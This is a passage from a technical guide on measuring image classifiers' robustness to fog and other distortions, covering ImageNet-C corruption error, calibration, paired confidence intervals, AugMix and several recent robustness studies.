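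### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

More accurate classifiers usually also do better on distorted images, so a high fog score may only reflect a generally good classifier. Effective robustness is the accuracy that remains after allowing for this. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* defines it as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{fog}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big),$$

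written here for fog, where β is the fog accuracy that an ordinary classifier with the same clean accuracy would have. To find β, the evaluator tests a number of ordinary classifiers, none of which had special training for robustness, and fits a line to their results. The study converts each accuracy *a* to its logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), before fitting. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and the points then lie closer to a straight line.

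The seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tables are enough for a rough version. Their fog scores give

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{fog accuracy})\approx 1.49\times\mathrm{logit}(\text{clean accuracy})-1.88,$$

and all seven lie within about two points of the accuracy it predicts. For a classifier with 70% clean accuracy, the line predicts 35% in fog. If the classifier scores 41%, its effective robustness is 6 points. An evaluator with only black-box access can use the same method by running public classifiers on the foggy files.

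The result depends heavily on which classifiers are used to draw the line. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) trained their own ResNet-50. Its clean error was 23.9%, the same as the earlier one's, but its fog corruption error was 75 instead of 66. This corresponds to 38.6% accuracy in fog, more than seven points below the line. AugMix, their method of mixing altered copies of the training images, raised fog accuracy by 6.5 points, to 45.1%. Because clean accuracy also rose, the new network is still about four points below the line, so its effective robustness is negative even though AugMix clearly helped.

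The study that defined effective robustness therefore recommends also reporting relative robustness, the direct gain over the same model without the intervention. *RobustFormer* uses the same name for a different measure. The models with and without the intervention have to come from the same training setup. Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, a copy of ImageNet-C's project notes, makes this point about the Patch Uniform method. Its mCE of 74.3 is only 2.4 points better than that of the ResNet-50 in the project's ranking, but 6.3 points better than that of the ResNet-50 its developers started from.

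Effective robustness is more useful to researchers than to buyers. A buyer choosing between finished products should generally take the one that is more accurate in the expected conditions, whether or not its accuracy on clean images explains the result.

### When the classifier returns scores

If a classifier returns a confidence score with its answer, the evaluator can check whether the score means what it appears to mean. As Hendrycks and colleagues explain, a calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the images to which it assigns 70% confidence. To measure the departure from this ideal, the evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins. In each bin, the evaluator compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is

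$$\sqrt{\sum_{i}\frac{n_i}{n}\,(\text{accuracy}_i-\text{confidence}_i)^2},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of answers in bin *i*. The 460 correct answers in fog might be spread over three bins like this:

| Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90% | 280 | 70% | 20 points |
| 300 | 60% | 120 | 40% | 20 points |
| 300 | 30% | 60 | 20% | 10 points |

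The RMS calibration error is √(0.4 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.1²), or about 0.18. Expected calibration error, another common measure, averages the differences without squaring them and gives 0.17. This example uses only three bins to keep it short, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues put 100 predictions in each bin. The number of bins affects the result, so a report should state it.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A classifier that guessed at random among 1,000 classes, with 0.1% confidence each time, would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless. Good calibration still lets a harbour operator send low-confidence answers to a person, but this safeguard fails if the classifier stays confident when fog makes it wrong. On small photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the average RMS calibration error of four ordinary networks rose from 5.7% on clean images to 23.0% on distorted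 ones.

Newer models do not always follow this pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models had lower calibration error on a newly collected set of ImageNet-style photographs than on the standard set, while older models had higher error. This can happen when a model is underconfident on easy images, because a drop in accuracy then brings its accuracy closer to its confidence. Calibration also depends on the type of distortion. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, the network Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated of 16 under moderate to heavy artificial cloud but only average under motion blur. A good calibration score under blur is therefore weak evidence of good calibration under fog.

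### Sampling error

Another set of 1,000 photographs would give a slightly different gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to estimate this uncertainty for tests of language models, and the same formulas work for images. The important step is to pair each foggy photograph with its clean counterpart in the calculation.

Score each photograph 1 if fog turned a right answer wrong, −1 if it turned a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the accuracy gap. With 320 photographs turning wrong and 20 turning right, the gap is 0.30 and its standard error is

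$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{320+20}{1000}-0.30^2\right)}=\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1000}}=0.0158.$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 30 points plus or minus 3.1. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would treat the clean and foggy accuracies as results from unrelated photographs:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times0.24}{1000}+\frac{0.46\times0.54}{1000}}=0.0208.$$

That gives plus or minus 4.1. The paired interval is narrower because photographs that are hard to classify when clean tend to be hard in fog too. If the sample contains many hard photographs, both accuracies fall, so the gap between them changes less. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 1,720 photographs in each condition to reach the same precision.

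Pairing helps in the same way when we compare two classifiers on the same foggy files. Suppose the second classifier gets 49% right and the first gets 46%. Only the second is right on 90 photographs, and only the first is right on 60. The paired interval for the difference is 3 points plus or minus 2.4, so the second classifier is probably better. Ignoring the pairing widens the interval to plus or minus 4.4, which leaves the order uncertain. Separate error bars for each classifier's score are not enough to compare them, because they do not show how often both failed on the same photographs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this point about rankings of language models. Publishing the individual answers lets anyone do the paired calculation, and *evalci* (2026) is a software library for this kind of comparison.

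The standard error also needs correcting when images are related. Testing 1,000 photographs at five fog severities produces 5,000 results, but these contain less information than results from 5,000 different photographs. The evaluator should average the five results for each photograph, then calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages. The evaluator should also group results from several frames of the same lorry. In one of Miller's language tests, which asked many questions about each passage, grouping the related questions tripled the standard error.

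### Variation between fog seeds

Miller separates the variation due to the choice of questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. In a fog test, clouds drawn from different seeds take the place of repeated answers. With *n* photographs and *K* clouds on each, the variance of the measured fog accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

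where *x* is the share of all possible clouds in which the classifier gets a given photograph right, and σ² is the variance of its result on that photograph from one cloud to the next.

Suppose the classifier gets 30% of photographs right in every cloud, 38% wrong in every cloud and the other 32% right in half of the clouds. Its average accuracy is 46%. With 1,000 photographs, the 95% interval is:

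| Test | Fog queries | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs, one cloud each | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 1,000 photographs, five clouds each | 5,000 | ±2.7 points |
| 5,000 photographs, one cloud each | 5,000 | ±1.4 points |

If the evaluator has labels for more photographs, it is much better to use extra queries on those than on new clouds for the same photographs. The interval calculated with one cloud per photograph already includes the variation between clouds, as long as each photograph gets a different cloud. If a program resets the random seed for every photograph, they all get the same cloud, and an unusually hard cloud lowers the score no matter how many photographs are tested.

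In this example, two runs on the same 1,000 photographs with different clouds would typically differ by about 1.3 points. Two evaluators who each test one classifier could mistake that for a real difference between the classifiers. ImageNet-C's project notes state a strong preference for the saved JPEG files for this reason, although every result then depends on the same set of clouds.

### A specimen results table

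The table below reports an invented fog test, with the running example at severity 3. The evaluator should state the classifier's version, the test dates, the number of photographs, the fog program, the seeds and the file format above such a table. This test uses 1,000 photographs, each with its own fog cloud, which is kept the same at all five severities. The ± figures are 95% intervals, and those for the gaps take into account that the results are paired by photograph.

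The average error over the five severities is 52.4%. Dividing this by AlexNet's 81.9% gives a fog corruption error of 64%, but this is only a rough comparison unless the images come from the released ImageNet-C files.

| Fog severity | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Answers changed | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% ± 2.6 | – | – | – | – | 0.05 |
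| 1 | 60.0% ± 3.0 | 16.0 ± 2.7 | 185 | 25 | 30% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 53.0% ± 3.1 | 23.0 ± 3.0 | 255 | 25 | 40% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 46.0% ± 3.1 | 30.0 ± 3.1 | 320 | 20 | 49% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 44.0% ± 3.1 | 32.0 ± 3.1 | 340 | 20 | 52% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 35.0% ± 3.0 | 41.0 ± 3.2 | 425 | 15 | 62% | 0.25 |

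## How much accuracy classifiers lose, and on which distortions

A standard image classifier from 2019 lost about 30 percentage points of accuracy in ImageNet-C's fog, and more under most of the benchmark's other distortions. Newer networks lose less on average. The ranking of distortions by accuracy lost varies between classifiers. Brightening is the mildest of the 15 for a network trained on ImageNet, but one plant-disease classifier from 2026 loses more accuracy to it than to any other distortion its developers tried.

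### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested seven networks trained only on clean images. Their results are old but include separate figures for fog. Mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 100 for AlexNet (2012) to 76.7 for ResNet-50 (2015). But relative mCE, which measures only the drop from accuracy on clean images, rose from 100 to 105, and all six later networks scored above 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that mCE had improved mostly because the networks were more accurate in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

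AlexNet labels 56.5% of clean images correctly and about 21% of distorted ones, averaged over all 15 distortions. For ResNet-50, the figures are 76.1% and 39%. Clean accuracy rose by 20 points and distorted accuracy by 18, so the average gap between them grew from about 35 points to 37.

The table shows four of the distortions, averaged over the five severities. The figures for distorted images are calculated from the published corruption errors.

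| Network | Clean | Fog | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Frosted-glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 18% | 11% | 18% | 17% |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2% | 21% | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 31% | 14% | 25% | 18% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 36% | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 39% | 21% | 27% | 19% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2% | 44% | 27% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 46% | 29% | 39% | 27% |

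Fog is an exception to the general conclusion. Accuracy in fog rose by 28 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50, more than under any other distortion and more than on clean images. The gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy in fog narrowed from 38 points to 30, while the gap for Gaussian noise widened from 45 to 47 and the gap for frosted-glass blur widened from 39 to 50. Fog was the seventh mildest of the 15 distortions for AlexNet and the third mildest for ResNet-50, behind brightness and JPEG compression. The relative mCE alone does not show this progress in fog.

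The claim that robustness barely changed also depends on subtracting accuracies, which favours a weak classifier like AlexNet. Measured as a share of clean accuracy, AlexNet keeps 20% in Gaussian noise and ResNet-50 keeps 38%. In fog, the share rises from 32% to 60%. Even for frosted-glass blur, where the gap widened most, it rises slightly, from 31% to 35%. Both calculations are valid, so the figures don't support a claim nearly as strong as "robustness did not improve".

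Severity levels aren't matched between distortions, so ResNet-50's 46% accuracy in fog and 29% in noise don't show that fog is easier. Comparing networks within a column is safer, because every network received the same distorted files.

### Larger networks and newer training

The picture had already begun to change within the same paper. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested newer designs in which layers combine more of the features computed earlier, each in a smaller and a larger version:

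| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 (larger) | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 (larger) | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

All four of the newer networks have a relative mCE below 100, so their accuracy declined less than AlexNet's, and the larger version did better in both families. ResNeXt-101's clean error is only 1.9 points lower than ResNeXt-50's, but its mCE is 6 points lower. The paper suggests that extra capacity and redundancy help larger networks perform more consistently on distorted images, though it offers this as a guess. Shrinking a network raised both error measures. CondenseNet, which saves space by removing connections, had an mCE of 80.8 and a clean error of 26.3%, while a version cut down further had 84.6 and 28.9%.

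By contrast, Wang and colleagues benchmarked models from early convolutional networks to large pretrained ones in their survey, and found that robustness does not necessarily grow with the size of the model or of its training data. Both findings can be true, since larger models may be more robust within one family even if size doesn't reliably predict robustness across families. Wang and colleagues also call the gains of large models negligible for the computing power required. That is a developer's judgement, and a buyer who pays a fixed price per picture has less reason to care about computation.

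*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for networks trained in two ways. The standard method makes 90 passes through the training images. The newer one makes 600 and alters the images more heavily, for example by blending two photographs or erasing a patch.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Standard | 71.4% | 86.2 |
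| MobileNetV2 | Newer | 72.1% | 86.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 75.7% | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Newer | 80.7% | 66.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Newer | 84.0% | 53.6 |

These scores can be compared with those from 2019 because the standard ResNet-50 has the same mCE in both papers, and its average accuracy of 39.2% on distorted images agrees with the 39% calculated above. Changing only the training recipe improved ResNet-50's mCE by ten points. MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, barely improved on ImageNet-C, although its score on a second benchmark with ten other distortions improved from 86.4 to 82.0.

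ConvNeXt-Base, a 2022 design, classifies roughly 58% of distorted images correctly, if we convert its mCE using AlexNet's average error. That is about 26 points below its accuracy on clean images, compared with a gap of 37 points for the standard ResNet-50. This is better evidence of a real change than anything in the 2019 table, because clean accuracy rose while the gap shrank considerably. Some of the gain may come from alterations to the training images that resemble the test distortions.

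ConvNeXt's mCE of 53.6 is an average over distortions, so it doesn't give the network's accuracy in fog, but that can be roughly estimated in two ways. If its fog error fell in proportion to its mCE, its fog corruption error would be about 46, or 62% accuracy. The line fitted to the seven older networks, which predicts fog accuracy from clean accuracy, gives 64%. Both estimates assume that fog still relates to the other distortions as it did in 2019, and the second extrapolates well beyond the networks used to fit the line. Running ConvNeXt on the fog files would give the actual figure and takes an afternoon.

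Switching to a newer network seems to help more than modifying an old one. Yang and colleagues list nine published methods for making ResNet-50 more robust. With these methods, its accuracy on distorted images ranges from 37.5% to 43.3%, compared with 39.2% for the unmodified network. Two of the nine are meant to imitate biological vision; one raised accuracy by 1.1 points and the other lowered it by 1.7. Yang and colleagues' own method reaches 42.7%, or 46.3% when the training images are altered more heavily. All of these are well below ConvNeXt's 58%, though ConvNeXt is also larger and was trained with newer methods.

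Clean accuracy is still an imperfect guide. On a smaller test with 100 classes, Yang and colleagues found that the compact networks MobileViT-S and ViT-Tiny had nearly the same clean accuracy, 85.4% and 84.5%. Their mCEs were 88.8 and 76.2, with the less accurate network well ahead. (Scores from the 100-class test shouldn't be compared with those from the full ImageNet-C.)

Image-text models and multimodal assistants are harder to place on this scale. Koddenbrock and colleagues' 2025 scores for CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN use CLIP as the baseline instead of ImageNet-C's AlexNet, and they don't cover fog. Ramachandran and colleagues tested commercial assistants on ImageNet-C, but an assistant's accuracy can also change by ten points or more depending on the prompt and the number of pictures in each request. Small differences between an assistant and an ordinary classifier therefore mean little.

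### Why fog and noise do different damage

Fog and noise both make an object harder to see, but they preserve different features of the image. Suppose a grey ship has a pixel value of 0.4 against a sky of 0.6. ImageNet-C's fog at severity 3 leaves 29% of the contrast in a photograph containing pure white, so the difference between ship and sky shrinks from 0.2 to 0.057, or about 15 of 255 grey levels. The remaining difference is faint but consistent, because the fog changes fairly gradually across the image and shifts neighbouring pixels by similar amounts. The ship's outline therefore stays in the same place.

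Gaussian noise at severity 3 typically changes mid-grey pixels like these by 0.18, each independently of its neighbours. The average difference between ship and sky is still 0.2, but the difference between any two single pixels typically varies by 0.18 × √2, or 0.25, so the ship's pixel is quite often the brighter one. If the classifier averages 16 neighbouring pixels on each side of the outline, the variation falls to a quarter of that, 0.064, and the difference of 0.2 stands out again. However, averaging also removes any detail smaller than the averaged patch.

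A program can undo much of the fog by stretching the contrast, and much of the noise by averaging nearby pixels. But stretching the contrast of a noisy picture amplifies the noise, and averaging a foggy one blurs it and leaves it just as pale.

Researchers also describe this contrast by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across a picture. A bank of cloud is a low-frequency pattern, and fur is a high-frequency one. Fog weakens the photograph at every frequency and adds a mostly low-frequency pattern. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs contain much less fine detail than broad shading, so the noise hides the fine detail first. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues that analysed robustness by separating low-frequency from high-frequency effects. They also cite a large 2024 evaluation in which several assumptions about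 how a network's biases affect its robustness failed to hold, so frequency is best treated as a description of the distortions and only a partial explanation of the errors.

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested two ways of processing images to make ResNet-50 more robust to distortions. In one experiment, they evened out the contrast in each region of every image and briefly retrained the classifier on these images. Its mean corruption error (mCE) improved from 76.7 to 74.5, with small gains on nearly all distortions, and its error on undistorted images also fell slightly. They also tried running a noise-removal program on the images before classification, which raised mCE to 82.1. The program was supposed to leave clean images nearly unchanged, but they suggest it probably removed fine detail from images with little or no noise, which hurt accuracy more than removing noise from the other images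 helped.

Training on noise does not reliably make classifiers more robust to other distortions either. Hendrycks and Dietterich retrained ResNet-50 to give similar outputs for an image with and without uniform noise. They tried several noise strengths, and every retrained version had a worse mCE than the original and did no better even on kinds of noise it had not seen. The Inception v3 that other researchers had trained on noisy images did worse than the ordinary one at every severity of uncompressed fog. An evaluator should therefore not infer a fog score from a noise score, particularly when a developer advertises a classifier as "noise-robust".

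Inside the network, the two distortions look more alike. Yang and colleagues measured how much the internal features of ResNet-18, the values that each layer passes to the next, change when the input does. For a feature *z* computed from a clean image *x*, and its counterpart *ẑ* from the distorted image *h*(*x*), the measure is

$$D=\frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the change in the image accounts for some distortions altering the pixels more than others. A feature counts as robust if *D* is below a chosen threshold. Under both fog and Gaussian noise, the early layers had many robust features and the later layers had progressively fewer, so a disturbance that the first layers mostly suppress can still grow before it reaches the output.

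They then switched off half of the channels in the network's first stage, keeping either the most stable half or the least stable half, and retrained only a final layer on clean images. Keeping the stable half gave a smaller accuracy gap. But the researchers ranked the channels separately for each distortion, so the channels that are most stable under fog may not be the most stable under noise. An evaluator with only black-box access can't make this measurement, but it may explain why two such different distortions can lead to similar wrong answers.

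### Specialised classifiers

ImageNet covers everyday objects and animals, while many buyers want a classifier for one narrow job. Three recent studies tested such classifiers on tissue samples, vegetable diseases and mango leaves, but only the mango study included fog.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, used PathMNIST, a collection of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes, of which 7,180 are for testing. They define the probabilistic robustness of a single image *x* with correct label *y* as

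$$R(x,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\Pr(\cdot\mid x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\gamma}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big].$$

Here δ is a random change to the image, no larger than γ, and the bracket is 1 if the classifier *f* still gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. If a classifier is right on 17 of 20 randomly blurred copies of one image, its estimated robustness on that image is 0.85. The average over all images equals degraded accuracy under the same random changes, so the average adds no new information.

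Its advantage is that it gives a value for each image. Suppose classifier A has a 70% chance of being right on every image, while B is always right on 70% of the images and always wrong on the rest. Both have 70% degraded accuracy. If a laboratory photographs each sample three times, with independent blur each time, A will be right at least twice on 78% of the samples, while B will still be right on only 70%. The same reasoning applies to a harbour camera that can wait for the next frame. To use the measure for fog, an evaluator would draw random clouds and strengths from a fog program and drop the limit γ, since fog changes pixels too much to count as a small perturbation.

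Zhang and colleagues tested two networks under blur, changes of colour and brightness, and pixelation. ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.7%:

| Distortion | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus blur | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Brightness, first condition | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Brightness, second condition | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

Motion blur reduced accuracy by far the most, by about 50 points for ResNet-18. A moving microscope stage can cause motion blur, though it seems unlikely when the slide is still. According to the paper, ResNet-50 has higher clean accuracy than ResNet-18 but isn't consistently more robust. In these columns, however, ResNet-50 does worse only once, by 0.14 points, which is too small to be meaningful. The results are better evidence that the more accurate network usually does at least as well.

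The second study, *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), tested a very small network of the same name that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, in 12 classes, on a cheap phone. Its developers applied five distortions at five severities to the 1,870 test photographs. Clean accuracy was 99.57%. Brightening reduced it to 90.21% at the mildest setting and 23.85% at the strongest, with an average drop of 43 points. Random guessing among 12 equally common classes would score about 8%.

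The paper calls brightening the most damaging distortion, and it did cause the largest average drop in accuracy. At severity 5, however, accuracy was slightly lower under noise (20.16%) and darkening (23.21%) than under brightening. Under noise, accuracy was still 97.11% at severity 2 but fell to 67.33% at severity 3. Brightening is therefore a bigger concern than noise for a farmer whose phone often overexposes and produces a little noise, but the reverse is true for someone with a very bad sensor. JPEG compression and blur lowered accuracy by only 7.7 and 9.2 points on average.

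Mandal and colleagues blame the training photographs, which were all taken under controlled lighting against a plain background. This is plausible, since AgroVisNet was never trained on overexposed leaves. ImageNet's photographs were taken in many kinds of light, and ResNet-50 still labels 68% of them correctly after brightening, its best result on any distortion. The comparison is rough because the two tests may not use the same brightness settings. The developers tested only AgroVisNet on the distortions, so it isn't clear whether a larger network trained on the same photographs would have done better.

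*From Code to Field* compared five networks on photographs of mango leaves altered with 19 distortions, including fog, at five severities. One of the networks, LCNN, is small and was designed for mango leaves. The study used 4,000 photographs, 500 for each of seven diseases and 500 of healthy leaves, and adapted ImageNet-C's program to apply the distortions. Its main score for single distortions is F1, which combines the share of a class's images that the classifier finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right. A perfect F1 is 1.

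| Network | Clean accuracy | F1 in fog | F1 in Gaussian noise | F1 in motion blur | mCE (ResNet-101 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 99.5% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 48.9 |
| VGG-16 | 99.4% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 63.4 |
| Xception | 97.9% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 94.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.1% | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 105.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.1% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 100 |

LCNN has the best clean accuracy and the best mCE, and the study recommends networks like it for use in the field. But it ranks fourth out of five in fog, with 14% more errors than ResNet-101, which misclassifies almost a third of the clean photographs. Fog is LCNN's second-worst distortion, after reduced contrast (F1 score 0.23) and slightly worse than altered colour saturation (0.46). Pixelation and stretching hardly affect it (0.99 and 0.98).

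LCNN and AgroVisNet, both small leaf classifiers, tolerate moderate damage to fine detail but fail when light or colour changes, which would make sense if they identify diseases largely by shade. *From Code to Field* instead interprets LCNN's scores as a sign that it has learned shapes. Testing LCNN on images of leaves with the right shapes and the wrong colours, and the reverse, would help to settle the question.

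The comparison between networks is weaker than it looks in the table. The distorted set came from all 4,000 photographs, 80% of which had been assigned to training, so the networks may have been tested largely on distorted versions of photographs they had already learned. LCNN's clean accuracy also suggests this, since it was 97% on the separate test photographs but 99.5% in the robustness comparison. The two ResNets did so badly on clean leaves, where VGG-16 exceeded 99%, that something probably went wrong in adapting them to the task. Their results are therefore poor evidence about whether deep networks in general are less robust, and ResNet-101 is a strange baseline for the mCE.

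LCNN's fog score of 0.33 does not predict how well it would work on misty mornings in an orchard. A grower photographs a leaf from perhaps half a metre away, and in real fog with a visibility of 60 metres, the leaf would keep more than 97% of its contrast, compared with at most 40% in ImageNet-C's mildest fog. The score may, however, be a fair warning that LCNN would do badly on photos taken through a steamed-up phone lens.

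## Telling robustness from familiarity with the distortion

Suppose two classifiers each label 60% of ImageNet-C's foggy photographs correctly. The first classifier's developer used no foggy images in training, while the second's applied ImageNet-C's fog program to a tenth of the training photographs. The first classifier handles fog without having trained on it, so it might also handle smoke or a dirty lens. The second was trained on this particular fog, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform in other conditions. An evaluator with only black-box access gets 60% from both and can't tell which one was trained on fog.

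Networks trained on distorted images can learn very little that carries over to other distortions. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which networks trained on some blurs could fail on other blurs, or on the same blur at different settings. They designed AugMix to train networks on a wide mixture of alterations, so that memorising any one of them would help little.

### How AugMix alters the training images

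AugMix makes new altered copies of each photograph during training. To make one copy, the program:

1. picks one to three operations at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of brightness levels, and applies them in sequence;
2. repeats this twice more from the original photograph, which gives three altered pictures;
3. averages the three pictures using random weights;
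4. blends that average with the original photograph in a random proportion.

For a photograph *x*, the result is

$$x_{\text{AugMix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x),$$

where chain*ᵢ* is the *i*-th sequence of operations, the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1, and *m* is the original's share. Take a pixel with a value of 0.4 that the three chains change to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.54, and with *m* = 0.6 the final value is 0.46. A long sequence of operations alone can wreck a picture, but the blending keeps the copy recognisable.

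The program makes two such copies of every photograph and adds a consistency term to the training objective. The term grows as the classifier's probabilities for the original and the two copies move apart. If the network labels the original a lighthouse and a copy a water tower, the term adds a penalty to the usual one for wrong answers.

In tests on 32-pixel photographs, most of the improvement came from varying the training images. A standard network misclassified 26.9% of distorted images. Training it on random chains of operations lowered this to 17.0%, mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term lowered it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, and the error on clean images also fell slightly, to 22.4%.

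To obey ImageNet-C's rule against training on its distortions, Hendrycks and colleagues excluded noise, blur and any operation that directly changes contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness from AugMix. Yet the corruption error fell most for contrast (from 79 to 58) and motion blur (from 84 to 66). One of the remaining operations evens out a picture's brightness levels, which also changes its contrast. AugMix can also average shifted copies of a picture, which produces something very like motion blur. The error for fog, which none of the operations closely imitates, fell only from 75 to 67, one of the smallest improvements.

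### Similar distortions under other names

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested the connection with blur directly. They trained several networks, each on images made by overlaying copies of a picture altered by one type of operation, and tested them on motion blur. Training on shifted, sheared or rotated copies helped considerably, although no network had trained on motion blur. Training on copies with altered colours did not help.

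To measure how closely a training alteration resembles a test distortion, they described each one by its effect on a neural network. They applied it to 100 photographs, recorded how the values in the network's last hidden layer changed, and averaged the changes into one list of numbers, *f*. The minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a distortion is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert.$$

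Here *A* is a sample of 100,000 alterations that the scheme can produce, and the second term is the average effect of the distortion. The distance is small if even one sampled alteration comes close to the distortion.

Mintun and colleagues used the minimum rather than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise. A developer who adds fog to a small share of the training images, or accidentally collects some foggy ones, may therefore get most of the benefit of training on fog.

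They compared the distance for 512 training schemes with the error on each of ImageNet-C's 15 distortions, using small photographs. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so schemes that came closer to a distortion generally produced fewer errors on it. The measure was less reliable for fog, where AutoAugment, a set of alterations chosen by a search program, did not fit the pattern.

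If similarity explains part of a gain on ImageNet-C, the gain should shrink on distortions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new distortions and chose the ten that lay farthest from ImageNet-C's by their measure, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They set the strengths so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. Papers write the new set's name as ImageNet-C with a bar over the C. The table gives the error rates of ResNet-50 after different kinds of training:

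| Training | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar distortions | Improvement on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| Photographs repainted in other styles | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 and 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 |
| Patches of Gaussian noise | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix and the noise patches look equally good. On the new set of ten distortions, AugMix keeps about 60% of its improvement, while the noise patches keep only about an eighth, which makes sense because ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise. The new averages also depend on a few distortions. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and the noise patches would be almost level with ordinary training, and AugMix would be about three points better than ordinary training.

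Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the smaller gains on the new set. Mintun and colleagues checked this by testing five networks whose robustness came mainly from something other than training on altered images. These networks' errors ranged from 3.4 points lower on the new set to 1.1 points higher.

### The same test on newer methods

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, used both sets of distortions to test a more elaborate recipe. They added pictures from an image generator to the training set, repainted some of the pictures in the styles of 1,000 paintings, and applied randomly chosen alterations as well. These are accuracies on 32-pixel photographs in 100 classes:

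| Training | ImageNet-C's 15 distortions | Dissimilar distortions | Improvement on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 46.7% | – |
| Generated pictures only | 51.1% | 50.0% | 3.0 and 3.3 points |
| Blending and pasting between photographs | 53.0% | 58.1% | 4.9 and 11.4 |
| Blank patches and noise | 62.4% | 55.9% | 14.3 and 9.3 |
| Full recipe | 71.1% | 61.6% | 23.0 and 15.0 |

Much of the full recipe's improvement is not specific to ImageNet-C, since about two thirds of it remains on the dissimilar distortions. Blending and pasting helped more than twice as much on those distortions as on ImageNet-C, so an evaluator who looked only at ImageNet-C would have underrated this technique. The results come from small images, and each is the best of three runs.

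Results for the same method also vary between laboratories. When Yang and colleagues compared methods on full-size photographs, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and by 4.6 on the dissimilar set, whereas Mintun and colleagues had found a smaller gain on the dissimilar set. Adding Yang and colleagues' own method to AugMix lowered mCE by a further 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raised it by 0.6 on the dissimilar set. The finished classifier therefore still needs testing on both sets, even if its developer says it used AugMix.

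### Models trained on the web

Many newer classifiers start from a model that has trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C can't measure how these models handle unfamiliar conditions, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They give three kinds of evidence, using LAION, an open collection of web images with captions:

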